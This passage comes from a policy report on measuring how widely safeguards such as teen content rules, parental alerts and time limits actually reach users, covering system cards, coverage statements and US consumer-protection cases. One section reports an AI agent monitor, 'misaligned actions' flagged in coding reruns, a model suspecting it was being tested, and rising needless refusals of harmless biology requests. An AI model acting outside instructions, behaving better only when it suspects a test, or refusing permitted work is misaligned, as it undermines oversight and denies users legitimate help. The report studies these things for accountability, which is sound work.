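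Lane-departure systems were on in 87% of the vehicles, ranging from 56% to 99% by maker. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that in 2016 they were on in only 51% of 983 vehicles from nine makers. In that earlier sample, systems with vibrating warnings were on more often than systems that beeped (54% against 46%). Most systems had an off button, but drivers of one Volvo model had to go through several menu steps to turn the system off, and 86% of them had it on.

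By 2023 a little over half of the vehicles had the setting in a menu, and four of the six makers used or offered vibration. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the rise in activation to these changes and to growing acceptance of the technology. The mix of carmakers differed between the two studies, which could account for some of the rise. Still, the public learned about a low activation rate and some likely causes without a manufacturer having to publish anything.

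The sample may be unrepresentative, because carmakers with embarrassing figures could decline to take part, and people who use a dealership's service centre in one metropolitan area may not be typical drivers. The observers also recorded whether a system was on but not whether it would warn the driver in time, so they measured *a* but not *t*.

Researchers could do something similar with chatbots by visiting schools or clinics and, with the consent of teenagers and their parents, checking the settings on each teenager's phone. ChatGPT's settings show whether it treats the user as under 18, and the researchers would know the teenager's real age, so they could measure *d* as well as *a*. With 400 teenagers, they could estimate an activation rate of 5% to within about 2 percentage points. The IIHS could check a car while its owner was away, but these researchers would need consent, and a teenager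 with a secret account could decline or show only the account that a parent knows about. The results would therefore probably overstate coverage, though by less than a survey of parents would.

### Comparing users with non-users

Even a perfect measure of coverage doesn't show whether a safeguard reduces harm. Comparing people who use the safeguard with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups usually differed before anyone turned it on.

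Project MYST (the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey), a study by Meta and the University of Chicago, shows the problem. It surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents in the 2023–24 school year. Meta didn't publish it, but lawyers obtained it as evidence against the company for trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles in early 2026. The study found "no link" between parents' monitoring and either teenagers' attention to their social media use or their ability to control it, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*.

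A survey like Meta's can't support the conclusion in ContentGrip's *Meta's internal study suggests parental controls don't curb teen social media overuse* that parental supervision had no measurable effect on compulsive use. According to the Albuquerque Journal, Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and paid expert witness for New Mexico, told the jury that the study had found more attempts at supervision among parents of heavy users than among other parents. If heavy use leads parents to step in, supervised teenagers will look worse than others even when supervision helps, and the survey could show no link despite a real benefit. The survey questions also covered monitoring in general, so the study is weak evidence about Meta's own tools.

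In court, Meta mostly addressed other matters. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that he couldn't recall the study, although documents suggested he had approved it. Meta's lawyers pointed to the findings about difficult life events and argued that such events, not the platforms, caused the Los Angeles plaintiff's troubles. Meta also says parents ask for monitoring tools and use them. That may be true, but it doesn't address the study's findings about results.

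The opposite bias is just as likely in other cases. Careful families may be more likely to set up controls, and their teenagers might have done well without them. Unless a company knows which bias is larger, it can't tell whether comparing users with non-users makes its safeguard look too good or too bad.

### Comparing everyone offered the safeguard with everyone not offered it

Medical researchers avoid this problem with intention-to-treat analysis. They randomly choose which people to offer a treatment, then compare everyone who was offered it, including those who never took it, with everyone who wasn't. Because the offer is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else.

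In a hypothetical trial, a company offers a parental alert to 1,000 families and withholds it from another 1,000. Of the families offered the alert, 200 accept. These tend to be the more worried families, and without the alert, 20% of their teenagers would have a crisis within a year, compared with 5% of teenagers in the other families. The alert prevents a quarter of the crises in families that use it.

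| | Families | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the alert and accepted | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Offered the alert and declined | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Everyone offered the alert | 1,000 | 70 (7%) |
| Everyone not offered it | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

Comparing users with non-users would wrongly suggest that the alert triples the risk of a crisis. The intention-to-treat comparison correctly shows that the risk across the whole service falls by one percentage point. If the offer has no effect on families that decline it, dividing that fall by the 20% uptake gives the effect among users, a fall of 5 points (1 ÷ 0.2), from 20% to 15%.

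The one-point figure is the product's average effect across everyone, so low uptake rightly lowers it. The five-point figure shows the effect the alert could have on the kind of family that accepts it. A company that quotes only the five-point figure leaves out the safeguard's coverage.

Lane-departure warnings are a close real-world example. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) compared cars that had the system with cars that didn't, whether or not the driver had left it on. The equipped cars had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant types, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. Earlier studies of trucks in the US and Volvos in Sweden had found reductions of about half. Jessica Cicchino, who ran the IIHS study, estimated that its results would have been similar if drivers had always kept the system on.

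Dividing the measured reductions by 0.51, the share of systems that were on, gives about 22% for all crashes and 41% for those with injuries. Only the injury figure is close to the earlier results, so low use probably explains just part of the difference. The institute found another likely cause when it looked at 631 crashes in which a car had drifted from its lane. In 34% of them the driver was physically incapacitated, so a warning could have done little to help.

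Buyers chose whether to pay extra for the system, and those who did may drive more carefully. A simpler analysis that ignored the drivers' age, sex and other characteristics found an 18% reduction instead of 11%. Adjusting for these characteristics removed over a third of the apparent benefit, and the drivers may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

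One of the few published estimates of how a default safeguard affected teenagers' behaviour comes from TikTok, which did not choose to release it. In 2023 the company set a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, who have to enter a passcode to continue. Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and faulty redactions in the state's complaint exposed summaries of internal documents.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app without the tool and 107 with it, a fall of 1.4%. It describes these as before-and-after figures, whereas ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* says that TikTok ran an experiment. The difference matters because use also changes with school terms and new features. Those changes could hide a small effect in a before-and-after comparison, but not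 in a large randomised experiment.

According to the complaint, TikTok's first measure of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and reducing teenagers' time on the app was not among its measures. The state also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. Use actually fell by about a seventh of that. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context, and it named the default time limit among its safeguards.

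The prompt was on by default, so *a* was probably high, and it is easy to detect that an hour has passed. Almost all of the loss came at *e*. The case is a useful warning for anyone who expects a switch to opt-out to solve the problem of low uptake. The prompt may still have helped some teenagers, because an average reduction of 1.5 minutes would also result if one in twenty spent half an hour less. Minutes are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a teenager who stops scrolling at midnight and sleeps gains more than one who skips a few videos after lunch.

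### Experiments that delay a safeguard

Often a company doesn't know whether its suicide alert works. If the launch will take several months anyway, the company can test the alert fairly by choosing at random which families get it first and comparing the groups until everyone has it. This doesn't permanently deny anyone the alert. Deliberately withholding it from half of all families would be hard to defend if the company had good reason to think it worked.

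The company could instead leave the alert available to all and randomly choose which teenagers see a prompt to invite a parent. It would then compare everyone who saw the prompt with everyone who didn't, using the same intention-to-treat method. It could also measure how much the prompt raises *a*. Either design would be much more informative than a fall in harm with no comparison group, which is all that Google reported for two-step verification.

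The main obstacle is the number of families needed, which rises sharply when uptake is low. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 8% to 7% in the invented trial, the company would need about 11,000 families in each group. If only 2% of families accepted the alert instead of 20%, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, and each group would need nearly 800,000 families. A company may therefore be unable to show whether an opt-in safeguard works if hardly anyone uses it.

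For the rarest harms, such as suicide attempts, even a very large company may have to measure an earlier outcome instead, such as whether a parent and teenager talked within a week of the teenager's serious conversation with the chatbot. Researchers should measure that outcome outside the product where they can. If teenagers respond to an alert by moving to a different chatbot, the company will see fewer at-risk conversations in its logs, and the safeguard will appear to have worked.

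Meta's settlement creates an opportunity for this kind of research. Facebook and Instagram will have to give teenagers a combined default limit of two hours a day and block access overnight, and Scientific American reports that the settlement will set up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. If Meta introduces the limits for every teenager on the same day, the foundation's researchers will have to rely mostly on comparisons over time. Randomly assigning teenagers different start dates over even two or three months would let the researchers measure the limits' effect on sleep and mood, as well as on time spent in the apps.

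## What system cards report and what a coverage statement would contain

The system card is the obvious place for a company to publish its measurement of a safeguard's coverage. But most of the safety material in system cards is tests of how a model behaves, so readers can learn a good deal about something close to *t*, and much less about *s*, *d* and *a*.

### What OpenAI's cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules for users under 18, a monitor that looks for AI agents acting outside a user's instructions, and a monitor that blocks help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The table shows the information OpenAI provides in the sections on these safeguards.

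| | Under-18 rules | Agent monitor | Misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | ChatGPT for break reminders; not stated for the rest | Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, but not the Chat Completions API | "All conversations" |
| Default state | On for users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 | On | On |
| Activation rate | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Sensitivity on real traffic | Test-set scores only | Not given | Test-set scores only |
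| Delay | Not given | Can act after the harm; no times given | Acts in real time; no times given |
| Exemptions | Not given | Some API requests that it can't pause | Looser limits for vetted users; their share of traffic not given |

OpenAI is most precise about the scope of the agent monitor. In the card's overview, it says it added monitoring to "all tool-using inference" outside the company. It later says the monitor doesn't run on the Chat Completions API, one of the two interfaces through which other firms use the model, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time on that interface. If developers can still use tools there with reasoning turned off, "all" is an overstatement. OpenAI also doesn't give the share of agent work that goes through each interface, so *s* is unknown for this safeguard too.

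The under-18 evaluations cover six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The test conversations come from difficult real cases, including some where the user tries to get around the rules. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna improved on its own predecessor in five, and its lower score on self-harm could be due to chance. OpenAI warns that these scores aren't estimates of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

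OpenAI ran these tests with the under-18 protections already in place, so the scores apply only when the system has recognised that the user is a teenager. They estimate *t* for hard cases when *s*, *d* and *a* all equal 1. They cover only the model's replies, not the software that decides whether to alert a parent.

Suppose the stricter rules exist on surfaces with 90% of at-risk use, and the system recognises the teenager in 80% of those moments and always turns the rules on when it does. Raising the test score from 90% to 95% would increase effective reach from 65% to 68%, if the score carried over to real use. With the model unchanged, recognising the teenager in 90% of those moments would increase it to 73%. A system card with only test scores would show only the first improvement.

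A score also applies to only one version of one model, and teenagers may be using another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), free users got a new default model for everyday chats on August 6, while subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The change came partway through Common Sense Media's first round of tests, so even the "before launch" results may combine two models.

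### How the choice of test changes the score

The Astra card reports two tests of how often models refuse dangerous biology requests, with very different results. In OpenAI's own test of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the models with safeguards and found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should refuse and Astra refused 82.9%. Astra's refusal rate was about 17 times its predecessor's in the first test and 1.25 times in the second.

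Both results can be right. OpenAI generated its prompts with software instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. It also tested the models without their external filters. Neither test used a random sample of user requests.

SecureBio also found that the stricter behaviour came with more needless refusals, which rose from 1% of harmless biology requests for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7% for Astra. A reader who saw only the refusal rate for dangerous requests would miss this increase.

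One part of the card comes much closer to measuring real use. OpenAI reran 50,319 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and flagged 42 of them (0.083%) for more serious misaligned actions, compared with 66 (0.131%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of the reruns, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better, but the reduction in flags was about the same when OpenAI looked only at tasks where no model showed such signs.

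The same layout would work for a safeguard for teenagers. OpenAI says that after launch it keeps monitoring the sensitive categories in its main safety tests "to evaluate online performance", so it probably already has some of the relevant figures.

A practical reason system cards lack coverage figures is that a company publishes a card on the day it releases a model, when few people outside the company have used it much. But OpenAI changed the Astra card on three later dates in September, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, so it could also add coverage figures after three months. Parental controls had also existed for almost a year when the card came out. A separate document for each safeguard, which every card links to, would probably work better, because a family's linked account outlasts many models.

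### Anthropic's and Google's reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic launched the previous pair, it expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for behaviour the model learned in training but not for filters, which differ between the two forms, so each form needs its own coverage figures.

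Anthropic has disclosed a lot about surfaces and exemptions, mostly outside its system cards, but it has not disclosed what share of traffic comes from exempt customers. The account of the contractor gap in its August 2026 Risk Report is a good example of how to disclose a failure.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed the apps and cloud services that offered the model, but a safeguard may be missing from some of them. Google gave its automated safety results mainly as percentage changes from the previous model, without the previous model's rates, so readers can't tell how often either model failed.

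### What outside reviewers have graded

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

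The low scores depend on a demanding standard that some of the same researchers helped devise. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to dismiss, because both figures use the same standard and at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind the 54%. But no company has shown that it can manage all of them together.

Several of the criteria are relevant to coverage. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set measurable indicators of whether a safeguard is working, with thresholds chosen in advance. A coverage rate could be one such indicator. They found that most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and that some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

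These grades measure what companies have promised in writing, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and practice can differ. Anthropic got the top score in December 2025, when its filters had already been off on the contractor platforms for about seven months. A coverage statement would complement the grades by recording where a safeguard was actually running.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade a wider range of disclosures each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New criteria and newly added companies probably explain part of the fall. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release and with what effects. Measuring coverage depends on information about this use and its effects.

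In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse. It advised developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify their conclusion. Developers could measure coverage as part of the reassessment. But the guidance focuses on stopping attackers, so a company could follow all of it without finding out how many families had linked their accounts.

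### The fields of a coverage statement

A coverage statement could be a single page for each safeguard, with the following fields:

- Safeguard and purpose: what it does, and which harm it should reduce.
- Eligible users: who they are, with an estimate of their number.
- Surfaces: where it runs, where it doesn't, and the share of at-risk use on each.
- Default: whether it is on, off or compulsory, and who can change it.
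- Recognition: the share of eligible users whom the system identifies.
- Activation rate: measured over eligible users, and also over at-risk conversations.
- Retention rate: with the period it covers and the number of people who turned the safeguard on.
- Sensitivity: measured on real cases, not only on test prompts.
- False positives: how often it acts without cause, and what share of its actions that represents.
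- Delay: how long it takes to act, including the slowest cases.
- Exemptions: which customers or uses it leaves out, and their share of traffic.
- Known failures: what went wrong, when, and for how many people.
- Date: the period the figures cover, and the versions of the model and detector.
- Method: how the company found the cases and who judged them.
- Uncertainty: the margin of error, and the share of traffic the company couldn't examine.
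- Checker: who verified the figures, and what data they had.

The choice of denominator matters most for the activation rate. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a product, the system recognises 50,000 of them, and 2,000 have linked accounts. The company could truthfully report an activation rate of 4% among recognised teenagers, but the rate among all eligible users is 2%. A company with a worse age detector would recognise fewer teenagers, so it could report a higher rate for the same number of linked accounts.

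Averages can also hide the delays that matter. If eight alerts arrive after half an hour and two arrive after three days, the median delay is half an hour and the mean is almost 15 hours. Reporting that 80% arrived within an hour and the slowest took three days would be more useful. Alerts that never arrived have no delay to measure, so they have to count against sensitivity.

Companies should also say whether a missing figure was never measured or was measured but not published. A parent or regulator should probably respond differently in each case.

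### A coverage statement for ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens combines several safeguards, and each needs its own coverage statement. The table shows two of these statements, based on public information. Cells are empty where no information is public.

| Field | Stricter content rules | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit harmful or unsuitable content on subjects such as self-harm and violence | Tell a parent when a teenager may be in serious danger |
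| Eligible users | Users aged 13 to 17; about 100 million weekly users under 18, according to press reports | Same |
| Surfaces | ChatGPT accounts, not the API; share of at-risk use unknown | ChatGPT accounts, not the API; disordered-eating alerts cover only ordinary chats |
| Default | On for users the system recognises as under 18 | On, but only once a family has linked accounts |
| Recognition | About 88% of minors, according to press reports | Same |
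| Activation rate | | |
| Retention rate | | |
| Sensitivity on real traffic | | |
| False positives | | |
| Delay | Up to two weeks to predict a user's age | Target of under an hour, after a wait of up to a few hours when accounts are first linked |
| Exemptions | Logged-out use; accounts that an adult has verified | Logged-out use |
| Known failures | Test accounts with a false birth date stayed in the adult version for seven days | No alerts on more than a dozen newly linked test accounts; OpenAI blames the wait after linking |
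| Date | Mode launched on August 18, 2026 | Disordered-eating alerts live from September 10, 2026 |
| Method | | |
| Uncertainty | | |
| Checker | Common Sense Media, using test accounts | Same |

Six of the 16 rows are empty. OpenAI has published most of what it designed the safeguards to do, and outsiders have reported the failures. To fill the empty rows, OpenAI would have to measure something, or publish what it has already measured, and explain its method.

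The number of linked accounts would be easy to report, but measuring how sensitive the alerts are would take more work. Torney and Radesky, who asked for both figures on launch day, warned that slow or unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

OpenAI promised in the launch announcement to "measure and publish what we are learning". Its commitments on teenagers also included transparency about how its systems *should* behave. The under-18 principles and evaluations partly meet that commitment, but parents would learn more from activation and sensitivity rates.

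Nearly every field in the coverage statement has a precedent. Discord and Snap disclosed how many teenagers had linked accounts, though only after senators asked. Meta published 30-day retention rates, YouTube publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking views with a margin of error, and Anthropic has described a serious failure in detail. A precedent is hardest to find for the sensitivity of a chatbot's crisis detector on real conversations. Rough estimates of that sensitivity are therefore acceptable at first, but companies have no similar reason to omit the number of linked accounts.

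### True statements that mislead

Companies can describe a safeguard with very low coverage in flattering terms without saying anything false. Take an invented chatbot with 2 million teenage users. A year ago, 8,000 of them had a linked parent. Another 13,500 have linked since, 1,500 have unlinked, and 20,000 are linked today. Over the year, 100,000 conversations warranted an alert, and the company sent 600 correct ones. It could make all of these claims:

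| Claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "93% of teenagers who linked a parent have stayed linked" | Only 1% of teenagers have a linked parent |
| "The number of linked teenagers has more than doubled" | The share rose from about 0.4% to 1% |
| "We alerted parents to 600 serious situations this year" | Another 99,400 conversations warranted an alert |
| "Alerts are available to every family" | 99% of teenagers don't have them |

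Meta's 90% retention rate for Take a Break has the same form as the first claim, and its announcement that enrolment in supervision had "more than doubled" has the same form as the second. Google's count of watermarked content, like the third claim, is a total without a denominator. Adding one number would fix the problem in each case.

"Available to" is the vaguest of these phrases. It can mean that a feature exists in a country, that a customer's plan includes it, or that the user already has it turned on. Only the last meaning is close to coverage.

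"On by default" can similarly mislead when the default applies to a small group. OpenAI lists both the content rules and the alerts for teenagers under the heading "Stronger protections, on by default". A parent who reads quickly could miss that the alerts require a linked account.

Developers should also report the starting point for any relative improvement, as OpenAI did when it gave both rates behind GPT-6 Sol's 36% fall in the more serious flags.

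The people who write announcements can make any of these claims without bad intent. They usually get their numbers from a product team, which tracks growth and retention to improve the product. A fixed set of fields would help honest writers and make it harder for others to mislead readers.

### Objections to publishing the figures

Once a number is public, companies have a reason to improve the number instead of the safeguard. A company could raise its activation rate by making accounts hard to unlink, or raise its sensitivity by redefining which cases count. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 explicit statements about suicide and 20 of 100 indirect ones, for a sensitivity of 50%. If the company decides that only explicit statements warrant an alert, its reported sensitivity rises to 80% even though teenagers are no safer.

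Publishing several figures together makes this harder, because a looser detector raises sensitivity but also produces more false positives. A log of changed definitions would help too, as long as the company recalculates old figures under the new definition. A subtler form of the problem is more difficult to solve, because a company that searches thoroughly for failures will find more of them, and its statement will look worse than one from a rival that didn't search. Many readers won't give the company the credit it deserves for a good method and a long list of known failures.

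Security is a better reason for secrecy, at least for some safeguards. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, which also contains details that might help attackers. An attacker could use a breakdown of a misuse filter's sensitivity by language or surface to find where the filter is weakest. This worry is stronger for systems that review conversations afterwards than for filters that visibly refuse, because attackers can find a visible filter's weaknesses by trying it but can't easily tell what a later review missed.

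The objection hardly applies to parental alerts, because knowing that 2% of teenagers have a linked parent doesn't make anyone more dangerous. A list of surfaces without alerts might help a teenager avoid an alert, but parents need that list, and OpenAI already publishes part of it on its help page.

For misuse filters, a company could publish ranges instead of exact figures. It should give a range for effective reach directly, since readers who multiply the ranges for coverage and sensitivity will get a wider, less informative one. If coverage is between 1% and 5% and sensitivity is between 50% and 80%, effective reach could be from 0.5% to 4%, an eightfold spread.

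A company could also delay publication until it has fixed the weakness, but the figures may be out of date by then. OpenAI published cards or updates for new models on August 6, September 3, September 22, October 7 (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)) and November 17 (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)). A sensitivity figure released six months late could describe a system that OpenAI had since replaced several times. Delay works better for disclosing a past failure than for reporting a current rate that parents rely on.

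A confidential audit avoids both problems, because an outside reviewer sees the exact figures and publishes only a conclusion. The evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that evidence withheld from the public had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Public documents can therefore give too favourable an impression, which a reviewer with more access can correct. But everyone else has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should at least be free to say whether the published figures are fair, and the company should disclose who paid for the review and what it held back.

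Competitors could learn about a company's business from the number of its teenage users or the amount of traffic on each surface. But most coverage figures are percentages, and an activation rate of 3% doesn't reveal whether a product has a million users or a billion. The retention rate is more informative alongside the number of people who turned the safeguard on, but a company could round that number. Commercial secrecy seems the weakest of the objections, particularly for companies that announce record user totals.

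Privacy limits both what a company can measure and what it can publish. Combining several months of data often makes figures safe to publish, but the privacy objection still applies to traffic from customers with no-retention contracts.

The cost seems modest for a large developer. Reading 40,000 sampled conversations at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or $200,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attack testing for Astra used 200,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour. The two costs are similar, though clinicians would charge more than $60 an hour and the company would need to repeat the work as the product changed.

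A five-person firm that has built a study app on someone else's model could not afford a $200,000 study. It could still report its surfaces, default settings, exemptions and activation rate, since these need little more than a query and an honest description. The developer of the underlying model could estimate the sensitivity of any filter it supplies and share the result with all its customers. That estimate might not hold for the small firm's users, who could be younger or write in another language, and few firms of that size could afford to check.

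## When leaving out coverage makes a safety claim misleading

Companies can mostly choose whether to publish coverage figures. But in the United States, a true statement can violate consumer protection law if what it leaves out makes it misleading.

### The US test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in a letter that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material. A material statement or omission is one likely to affect their choices about the product. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. It judges an ad as a whole, from the viewpoint of the people the ad targets. If reasonable people could understand the ad in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

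Under the FTC's test, an omission is deceptive when people need the missing fact to avoid being misled by a claim or by an expectation they could reasonably have. But the FTC also says that "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers," so companies have no general duty under this test to publish their safeguards' coverage.

Suppose a company announces that 90% of the teenagers who turned on its break reminder kept it on, but doesn't mention that only 2% turned it on. Parents could correctly conclude that the reminder's users like it, but some might also wrongly conclude that most teenagers use it, a mistake the company could have prevented by including the 2%. The company could reply that the words "who turned on" make the group clear. A regulator could test that claim by showing the announcement to two groups of parents, adding the 2% for only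 one group, and asking both what percentage of teenagers use the reminder. If the parents who didn't see the 2% guessed 40% on average, the company would have a hard time defending its wording.

The FTC generally treats safety claims as material, but leaving out the uptake figure may not be. A parent could argue that other families' habits don't matter, since the reminder works the same way on her son's phone however few people use it. The figure matters most to a parent who thinks the reminder is already on, because learning that 98% of teenagers don't have it gives her a reason to check. An announcement is therefore most likely to be deceptive when it suggests that families are protected without doing anything. A company that says only "parents can turn on alerts" probably doesn't need to add how many have.

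### How far each case went

No court appears to have ruled on whether leaving out a low activation rate is deceptive in itself. These five cases are relevant but carry very different weight.

| Case | Furthest stage | Finding that the company misled people |
|---|---|---|
| FTC against Zoom, 2020 | Settlement | None |
| FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors against NGL, 2024 | Settlement | None |
| States against Meta, Oakland, 2026 | Settlement during the trial | None |
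| New Mexico against Meta, 2026 | Jury verdict and judge's order | Yes, though Meta says it will appeal |
| Florida against OpenAI, 2026 | Complaint | None |

The FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants in a meeting see and hear it, since at least 2016. But Zoom held keys that could have given it access to most meetings. The claim was true on only one deployment surface, a product that customers ran on their own servers. Zoom agreed to stop misrepresenting its security and to have outside assessors check it every two years. It paid nothing, and two of the five commissioners dissented.

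NGL ran an anonymous messaging app that was popular with teenagers. It advertised that its AI moderation filtered out bullying, but the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors alleged that this was untrue. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18.

These two cases suggest that a company takes a legal risk if it exaggerates where a safeguard runs (*s*) or what it catches (*t*). They are weaker evidence about failing to disclose low uptake, because the FTC accused both companies of making false statements, not of leaving a number out of true ones.

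### The trial in Oakland

In their case against Meta, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued that the company had withheld information parents could have used, including the 1.8% uptake of Instagram's Take a Break feature. Michigan Public reported that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, agreed that parents want good information about risks but objected to lawyers and reporters "taking small bits from much larger documents".

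George Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist, testified that he had told his manager that few people were using the safety tools. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* quotes a Bloomberg report that the manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against upcoming lawsuits. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, it suggests that the tools had some value to Meta even if hardly anyone used them. It doesn't show that parents misunderstood the announcement.

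If Meta measured the 1.8% only after the launch, Mosseri couldn't have included it in his 2021 post about the 90% retention rate, though he could have said how many teenagers turned the reminder on in the early tests. The omission is harder to excuse in 2024, when Meta had two years of data and gave senators a similar retention rate. But an answer to a Senate committee isn't an advertisement, so consumer law may not apply to it.

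Meta settled on August 26, eight days after the trial began, so the court never decided whether the omission was deceptive. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

### What Meta agreed to

The judge approved the settlement the same day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the court documents and gets a total between about $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. The difference depends largely on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, perhaps because it also settled with Texas for about $1 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, according to the Free Speech Center.

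Teenagers will have a default two-hour daily limit and an overnight block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent will be able to loosen either. Pauses will appear after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice will appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use. These defaults should bring *a* close to 1 among the teenagers Meta recognises.

Meta's two-hour daily limit doesn't count messaging or videos of 22 minutes or longer. A teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram, half of it messaging, will never reach the limit. In the opening summary of its announcement, Meta promises "strict daily time limits teens can't turn off" (Meta, 2026). That is true, but a parent could easily take it to mean that no teenager will spend more than two hours a day in the apps.

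The settlement's most useful terms for measuring coverage concern age checks. Within a year, any outside company's method that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For a method that Meta builds itself, the limits are 7% and 14%, falling to 5% and 10% after two years. The settlement calls these errors false positives, but for a safeguard meant to protect teenagers they are misses. If Meta had the same number of users at each age from 13 to 17, its own method could miss at most 9.8% of them after one year and 7% after two. Journalists have reported a 12% miss rate for ChatGPT.

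These limits amount to a legal minimum for *d*, which no AI company appears to have accepted for a chatbot. An accredited tester has to check each method every year, including its accuracy across race, gender and disability. However, a method can work better on a tester's volunteers than on teenagers who are trying to pass as adults. The settlement partly deals with this by limiting how often someone can retry an age check. Meta must also treat anyone whose age it hasn't assessed within 14 days as a teenager, whatever birth date they gave.

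Meta must also give its independent auditor data on how well the pauses work for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day, and separately for those who average at least 90. This should prevent a good result among light users from hiding a poor one among heavy users. The settlement also requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

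The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta again advertised a high retention rate for a tool that few people use, the states could argue that it had broken a court order, and they wouldn't have to begin a new case.

### New Mexico's verdict and order

New Mexico accused Meta of failing to tell teenagers about the risks of its platforms. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total.

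The jury's count roughly measures how much the missing information mattered. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. Their count equals about 38% of the 195,453 New Mexico teenagers who used Instagram in March 2024. The true share is probably lower, since the case covered more than one month's users. The count is also a round number, and TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) says the jurors deliberated for a single day.

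Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then held a second trial, without a jury. On August 6, he ruled in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order a company to reduce. He also found that Meta's published figures on how common rule-breaking content was didn't adequately inform young users of the risks.

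One reason was that they were hard to find. To reach them in the app, a user had to open a menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines. A company that publishes its coverage figures on an equally obscure page might get little legal protection from them.

The other reason was what the figures measure. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, said they measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. His claim seems too strong for prevalence estimates based on random samples of views, which include content the software missed. But a parent can learn little about a teenager's experience from an average over all views. If 0.05% of views were of posts that broke the rules and a teenager saw 500 posts a day, she would see one of these about every four days on average, and more often if the app had learned to show her such posts.

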